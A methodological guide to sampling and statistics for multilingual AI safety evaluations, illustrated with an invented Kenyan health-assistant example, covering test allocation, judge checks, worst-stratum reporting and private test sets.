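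Personas can still help find failures, even if they are unrepresentative. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that automated tools could explore a large space of prompts while people define the risks and examine unclear cases. But if adding personas reveals more failures, the change in wording may be the cause, since Neuwinger and colleagues found that changing the words in a template can also reveal more failures. A fair experiment would compare the personas with an equal number of rewordings that have no persona.

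Simulated users need a stricter check when evaluators use them to estimate how an agent will treat real people, because a simulation can match the overall average and still be wrong about each group. Suppose an agent handles requests safely for 80% of people in one group and 60% in another of equal size, but for 70% of the personas in each group. The simulation gets the average right but misses the 20-point difference between the groups. To detect this, evaluators would have to give real people from each group the same tasks as the personas and compare the results group by group.

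## How to design an evaluation suite that samples deliberately

Nobody can compare an assistant's safety for two groups of users unless the evaluator decided in advance to test both groups and gave each enough tests. Sampling deliberately means making such decisions before writing any prompts, in roughly this order:

1. State the claim that the results will support.
2. Define the target population.
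3. List its strata by language, domain, setting and kind of user.
4. Find a sampling frame for each stratum.
5. Divide the tests between the strata.
6. Search for failures within each stratum, on a separate budget.
7. Check the judge against people in each stratum.
8. Publish the results by stratum, and say what the tests left out.

### From a claim to a list of strata

Suppose a health service in Kenya wants to release an assistant that answers patients' questions in text chat. The claim that the assistant is safe is too broad for the service to test, so it chooses a narrower one, that the assistant rarely gives an unsafe response to a harmful health request in the languages its patients use most. This claim doesn't cover voice messages, images or work as an agent, so the service would need new tests before adding them. All the figures in the table are invented.

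| Stratum | Share of harmful requests | Expected failure rate | Sampling frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70% | 1% | Random draws from an earlier version's logs |
| Swahili | 20% | 3% | Random draws from the same logs |
| Swahili and English mixed | 8% | 8% | The same logs, after bilingual staff pick out the mixed messages |
| Somali | 2% | 20% | New requests from Somali-speaking health workers |

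The language shares have to be shares of harmful requests, because the claim is about those requests. Shares of all messages are easier to get from logs, but they may differ. If Somali made up 4% of harmful requests and English 68%, the overall failure rate would be 2.7% instead of 2.3%, and running more tests would not reveal the mistake.

Text from the web would be a poor sampling frame for most of these strata. English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, while some languages with hundreds of millions of speakers have few. For the Somali frame, health workers would write requests they have heard or can imagine, so the stratum's margin of error covers requests like theirs and may not cover what patients type at home.

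Besides language and subject, it can be useful to stratify test cases by how users reveal a problem. To illustrate their recommendations, Yu and colleagues built a small mental health benchmark, which they limited to American teenagers because the risks vary between populations. They varied whether the teenager revealed the problem directly, indirectly, through role-play or gradually over several messages. A model that handles an open statement well might still miss a hint.

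A suite can easily have too many categories to test in every combination. Ten languages, twelve domains, three settings and four kinds of user make 1,440 combinations, or fewer than two tests each from a budget of 2,000. A team can instead set a total for each language and each domain without trying to fill every combination. It would then have 200 tests per language and about 167 per domain, but it couldn't tell whether medical questions in Swahili are unusually risky. If there are forty small languages and money for five, choosing the five by lottery gives a rough estimate of the average across all forty, which choosing the five with the most translators would not.

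### Dividing 2,000 tests

Write W for a stratum's share of the target population, p for its failure rate and n for its number of tests. If the tests are independent random draws within each stratum, then

overall rate = sum of W × p,

95% margin = 1.96 × √(sum of W² × p(1 − p)/n).

Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, gives the smallest overall margin of error for a fixed number of tests. Proportional allocation sets the number of tests in each stratum, n, in proportion to the stratum's share, W, while Neyman allocation makes n proportional to W × √(p(1 − p)), the share times the standard deviation. One more test in a stratum reduces the overall variance by about W² × p(1 − p)/n². If that reduction is larger in Swahili than in English, moving a test from English to Swahili lowers the overall variance. The allocation is best when the reductions are equal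 across strata.

For the health service, the standard deviations are 0.099, 0.171, 0.271 and 0.400. Multiplying each by its language's share gives 0.0696, 0.0341, 0.0217 and 0.0080, which add up to 0.1335. English gets 0.0696/0.1335 of the 2,000 tests, or about 1,044. The table compares four ways of dividing the tests, with margins in percentage points. The last row reserves 300 tests for Somali and divides the rest by Neyman's rule.

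| Allocation | English | Swahili | Mixed | Somali | Overall margin | Somali margin | Failure rate without weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1,400 | 400 | 160 | 40 | 0.65 | 12.4 | 2.3% |
| Neyman | 1,044 | 511 | 325 | 120 | 0.58 | 7.2 | 3.8% |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0.71 | 3.5 | 8.0% |
| Neyman with a minimum | 944 | 462 | 294 | 300 | 0.60 | 4.5 | 5.3% |

The choice hardly affects the overall margin, but it changes the Somali margin by a factor of more than three. With 40 tests, the service would learn only that the Somali rate is between about 8% and 32%. Reserving 300 tests for Somali reduces overall precision by 0.02 points compared with pure Neyman allocation, which seems well worth it.

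The last column shows why the results need reweighting. Equal allocation would produce about 5, 15, 40 and 100 failures, or 160 out of 2,000, and a careless report would give the failure rate as 8%. Weighting each stratum by its share gives

0.70 × 1% + 0.20 × 3% + 0.08 × 8% + 0.02 × 20% = 2.34%.

Neyman's rule needs failure rates that nobody knows yet. A planner who guesses the same rate for every stratum ends up with proportional allocation, which makes the overall estimate only slightly worse but gives the Somali stratum only 40 tests. A pilot can provide better guesses, but if a stratum's 50 pilot prompts produce no failures, its estimated standard deviation is zero and the rule assigns it no further tests. Adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to each stratum's pilot results avoids this.

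The margins are also approximate when failures are few. For five failures in 500 English tests, the formula gives a failure rate of 1% plus or minus 0.9 points, but an exact method gives a range of about 0.3% to 2.3%.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using power analysis to calculate how many tests are needed to reliably detect a difference that matters. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 3% failure rate in Swahili messages and an 8% rate in mixed messages, the service needs about 320 tests of each. Proportional allocation provides 400 Swahili tests and 160 mixed ones, which would detect the difference only about 58% of the time.

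The best allocation also depends on the cost of each test. Expert annotation for the TRIDENT benchmark cost about $7 for each prompt kept, so 2,000 prompts at that rate would cost about $14,000. When costs differ between strata, the most efficient allocation divides each stratum's Neyman figure by the square root of its cost per test. If a Somali test costs four times as much as the others, the number of Somali tests relative to the others is halved. This is efficient for estimating the overall rate, but it takes tests away from the group the service knows least about, which is another reason to set a minimum.

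A weighted result can also measure something other than what a reader expects. In their mental-health example, Yu and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm in conversations about suicide attempts is about 14 times that of Claude Sonnet 5. Both models gave below-standard responses 12.5% of the time. The difference comes from the estimate that ChatGPT has 59% of the use and Claude 3%, a ratio of almost 20. The weighted estimate is useful for deciding where an improvement would reach the most teenagers, but it doesn't show that one model responds worse to a given teenager.

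### Why translations are not independent items

An evaluator who runs 315 prompts, each in ten languages, gets 3,150 rows of results. A request that is hard to refuse in English is probably also hard to refuse in Thai, so the rows repeat some information. As with personas played by one model, the effective number of items is the number of rows divided by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is now the number of versions of each prompt and r is the correlation between the results for any two versions.

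With an assumed correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 3,150 rows carry as much information as about 573 independent items. A margin of error that treats every row as independent is too narrow by a factor of about 2.3. Translating the prompts into ten more languages would double the rows but raise the effective number only to 600, and only writing new prompts could raise it past 630. If the correlation were 0.2, the original rows would be equivalent to 1,125 independent items, so evaluators should estimate the correlation from their own results.

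This applies to the average across languages. Using the same prompts helps when measuring the gap between two languages, because the difficulty the versions share cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error on the gap is about 29% narrower than with separate prompts for each language.

In the health service's equal design, the 2,000 tests could be 2,000 different requests or 500 requests, each in four languages. Translating would keep the same margin within each stratum, but with a correlation of 0.5 the overall margin would widen from 0.71 to 0.97 points. It would also cover only 500 different patient requests. A reasonable compromise is to translate a core set for measuring gaps and write the rest separately in each language.

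The official joint test led by Singapore's AI safety institute used 699 prompts in up to ten languages. On the same assumption, its results would contain no more information than about 1,270 independent items. The prompts were also unevenly divided. Vij and colleagues list 251 on jailbreaking, 148 on privacy and 100 each on three other kinds of harm, so a plain average over prompts would give jailbreaking 36% of the weight, a figure that wasn't based on the share of real requests that are jailbreaks.

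NIST recommends statistical models that separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In its data, leading models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of logic questions and a set of questions about tables. On the logic questions, more of the variation came from models answering the same question differently each time, so repeated attempts would help. On the table questions, more of it came from differences between questions, so adding new questions would help more.

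### Searching for failures and checking the judge

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several leading models earned "Very Good" or "Good" ratings on AILuminate, a widely used safety benchmark, but that every model tested became less safe under adversarial prompts. An evaluation suite therefore needs to search for failures as well as draw prompts at random.

An evaluation suite that includes an adversarial search should keep the search results out of the failure rate. If 500 random English tests produce five failures, adding 50 successful attacks would raise the English failure rate from 1% to 10%. The report can instead list what the search found in each stratum and how much effort it took. The effort should be similar across strata, because a week of searching in English and an afternoon in Somali would probably make English look less safe than Somali. If the search reveals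 a new kind of failure, the next round can include it as a stratum.

The judge needs its own sample from each stratum. If the health service checked 200 responses in proportion to use, only four would be in Somali. The effect of judge errors also depends on how common failures are:

measured rate = true rate × share of unsafe responses caught + (1 − true rate) × share of safe responses wrongly flagged.

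Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses in every language, and catches 90% of unsafe ones in English but 75% in Somali. If 1% of English responses and 20% of Somali responses are actually unsafe, the judge would flag 2.9% in English, mostly false alarms, and 16.6% in Somali, so a twentyfold difference would look less than sixfold.

People can correct this without labelling every response. In Somali, the judge would flag about 83 of 500 responses. Somali speakers check all 83 and confirm that 75 are unsafe. They then check a random 100 of the 417 that the judge passed and find six unsafe, which implies about 25 among the 417. The corrected estimate is (75 + 25)/500, or 20%. The margin of error widens from 3.5 to about 4.9 points because the 25 is an estimate. The International Network mentions a more general technique, prediction-powered inference, which combines many automated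 labels with fewer human ones.

Reading the responses also catches faults that no correction formula would. The National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights group, tested whether language models steer homebuyers of different races towards different neighbourhoods. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organisations signed, reports that manual checks found invented content and broken prompt templates that automated scoring had missed. The letter also warns that the company behind a judge model may withdraw it. To compare results from year to year, an evaluator should keep the responses so that a replacement judge can score both sets.

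### Reporting the worst stratum

An average can hide a stratum where the model is unsafe most of the time. Yong and colleagues show this with scores that Wenxuan Wang and colleagues published in 2024. The scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean fewer harmful responses.

| Model | English | Arabic | Hindi | Japanese | Bengali | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.0 | 90.8 | 81.7 | 79.0 | 62.6 | 85.6 | 62.6 |
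| PaLM-2 | 89.7 | 82.6 | 83.0 | 70.1 | 78.1 | 82.2 | 70.1 |
| Llama-2 | 85.4 | not given | 63.5 | 71.0 | not given | 77.5 | 63.5 |
| Vicuna | 94.0 | 43.4 | 36.8 | 60.2 | 18.4 | 69.3 | 18.4 |

The averages also include Chinese, French, Russian, German and Spanish. Vicuna's average of 69.3 looks mediocre, but its score in Bengali is 18.4. ChatGPT has a better average than PaLM-2 but a worse minimum, so the choice between them depends on whether a developer cares more about safety in typical languages or in the least safe one. These models are old, and the figures don't measure the safety of current ones.

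Llama-2's average also omits two languages, including the one where Vicuna does worst. On the eight languages that both models have scores for, Vicuna averages 78.9 and Llama-2 averages 77.5, which reverses their order. Averaging over whichever strata have results can therefore favor a model with missing scores. Evaluators should compare models only on the strata they share and show which scores are missing.

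The minimum tends to make the worst stratum look worse than it is, because the worst of several noisy results is usually bad partly by chance. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 5% in each of ten languages, and an evaluator runs 100 tests in each. The worst language will show a failure rate of about 8.6% on average. With 1,000 tests in each, the figure falls to about 6.1%. Small strata give noisier results, so they are the most likely to come out worst or best by chance.

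The cleanest remedy is to find the worst stratum with one set of prompts and measure it again with a new set. If there is no money for that, the evaluator can widen the intervals. With ten strata, 99.5% intervals instead of 95% ones keep the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, but make each margin about 43% wider. Statistical models that pull noisy results towards the average also help, but they can hide a small group with a high failure rate. The health service doesn't need to worry much about this noise if it uses the equal design, because the 20% failure rate for Somali is far above the next-worst rate of 8%.

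Publishing the number of tests and failures in each stratum lets readers apply their own weights. A clinic whose patients mostly speak Somali could ignore the 2.34%. The report should also estimate the share of requests that no stratum covers. If the service later extended its claim to all text requests, and 5% of those were in untested languages such as Kikuyu and Luo, the overall failure rate could be between 2.2% and 7.2%.

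### What existing standards and commitments ask for

Developers and evaluators can already choose from several guides. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger et al., 2025) describes the safety benchmark of MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that makes AI benchmarks. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi et al., 2026) advises on which African languages to include in such benchmarks. The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* is a joint commitment with companies, governments and other funders. The table compares these with earlier sources.

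| Source | What it asks for or offers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | A defined scope, representative sampling, held-out items, a justified sample size and error analysis | Which users and languages to include, and how many tests each gets |
| International Network | Power analysis, judge checks and worst-case statistics for assessing risk | How to build new tests, red-team or test agents |
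| NIST | Stated assumptions, and separate estimates for a fixed benchmark and for similar questions | Groups that the questions don't cover |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Grades for a chat system overall and on each of 12 hazards | Longer conversations, agents and local differences |
| Azime and colleagues | Four levels of readiness for African languages | How safe any model is in them |
| Gates Foundation | Open language data, and benchmarks to track progress | Any required safety test or maximum failure rate |

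Bean and colleagues' checklist comes closest to a full procedure. They ask benchmark makers to publish their answers and explain every item they skip, which would show readers when a language wasn't tested. But they wrote the checklist for all kinds of benchmarks, so a developer could complete it honestly for an English-only test.

NIST's guidance is voluntary. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft that covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NFHA and its co-signers objected that the draft gives too little guidance on discrimination. They want results broken down by race, sex, disability and other protected characteristics, and stricter standards for uses such as housing, lending and healthcare. Their argument is strong for those uses, because an evaluator can follow every statistical recommendation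 and still publish a single average. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), NIST published another draft in August that sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations.

The International Network notes that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show external validity, meaning that the results hold in real conditions. Deliberate sampling has the same purpose, but the term "external validity" alone doesn't specify which languages a developer should test.

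AILuminate is larger than most suites. MLCommons lists 24,000 prompts per language, half of them private, so each half averages 1,000 prompts per hazard. If those prompts were independent, the margin of error on a 1% failure rate for one hazard would be about 0.6 percentage points. But MLCommons publishes results only for English and French, and Chinese and Hindi are still in development. Ghosh and colleagues also apply the same safety policy in every country. An overall grade also can't reflect how often a particular product's users raise each hazard.

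As part of MLCommons' work on the regional gap, *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) sets a target of text-and-image prompts from at least six regions of East and South Asia, in at least 11 regional dialects. It describes a pilot set of more than 7,000 such prompts, which native speakers check for local relevance. These prompts address the main weakness of translated tests, but they don't by themselves provide the shares needed to weight the results.

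Azime and colleagues rate 15 African languages as fully ready for safety benchmarks, 10 as mostly ready, 33 as emerging, and all the others as needing basic support. They looked at each language's amount of web text, machine translation quality and number of speakers, and at whether a country where it is spoken has an AI policy. Swahili and Somali are fully ready, while Kikuyu, Luo and Kamba, which millions of Kenyans speak, are only emerging.

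It makes sense to build tests first in languages that already have data and reviewers, because a benchmark without them would be unreliable. But choosing which languages to make claims about in the same way would be convenience sampling again. Models handle these languages best, so their failure rates may not predict the rates in other languages. Those rates could be higher, but they could also be lower, because a model that doesn't understand a request may be unable to give a harmful response.

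The Gates Foundation's partners include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and the OpenAI Foundation, along with public bodies in countries such as Senegal, Ethiopia and the UK. They aim to enable 3.4 billion speakers of under-represented languages to use AI in their own language within five years. They promise to track progress honestly and handle data responsibly, but no company commits to measuring or publishing its failure rates by language. If the partners succeed, the strata that safety tests now leave out will contain many more users.

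The GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* already has 4,216 verified tests in African languages and mixtures of languages, selected from more than 42,000 attacks by 320 participants. It is a valuable sampling frame for finding failures, but not for estimating how often users in Africa encounter them.

### Keeping a suite from becoming a training target

A published suite becomes less useful as developers train on its prompts or similar ones. Bean and colleagues note that models did significantly better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, than on new problems of the same kind. They recommend keeping some items private and checking whether a model was trained on the public ones.

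Comparing failure rates on public and private prompts only works if the evaluator splits the prompts at random. Suppose a model fails on 1% of 500 public prompts and 4% of 500 private ones. The 3-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 1.9 points, so it is unlikely to be chance, and the developer has probably tuned the model to the public prompts. If the private prompts were written later or by other people, the model might fail more often on them because they are harder.

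Private prompts don't stay private, because a developer can see them whenever someone runs them through its servers. Evaluators can replace a quarter of the prompts in each round and use the rest to compare results over time. Governments can also run the tests themselves. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a NIST programme that tests models on hidden data, although it begins with image analysis rather than safety.

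Keeping a suite private makes its coverage harder to check, since outsiders can't see whether it contains any Swahili. An evaluator can mostly solve this by publishing the strata, the number of prompts in each and the selection method, and hiding only the prompts.

Evaluators can also overfit a suite to one model by adjusting instructions and scoring rules until the results look right. The International Network advises making such adjustments on separate items and suggests, as a starting point, keeping 20% to 30% of the items for the final result. Splitting the 120 Somali tests under Neyman allocation this way would leave only 24 to 36 for the final result. A small stratum therefore needs tuning items in addition to those in the plan.

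### Where a small team can start

The International Network says it is an open question which parts evaluators with few resources should do first. Limiting the claim to what was tested is a good candidate, because it requires no new tests. A team that has tested only English chat can say so in the first sentence of its report and list the other strata as untested.

Next, the team could write 50 harmful requests and have native speakers translate or adapt them for the three languages or settings that worry it most. Including the originals, this gives 200 responses. At three minutes each, people can read them all in about ten hours, without a model judge. Using the same requests throughout works well here because the aim is to spot large gaps.

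Fifty prompts are enough to detect a high failure rate in a stratum. If the failure rate in Somali is 20%, the chance of seeing two or fewer failures is about 1 in 800. But fifty prompts are not enough to show that a stratum is safe, since a run with no failures is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%. A language with a 5% failure rate would produce no failures about one time in thirteen.

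The team then uses the pilot results to decide where to run the remaining tests. A stratum with several failures may need a fix before the team estimates its failure rate more precisely, so the remaining tests can go to strata with few or unclear failures. If the speakers find that most of the Somali responses are nonsense, the assistant shouldn't offer Somali yet, and the team can leave the language out of both the product and the claim.
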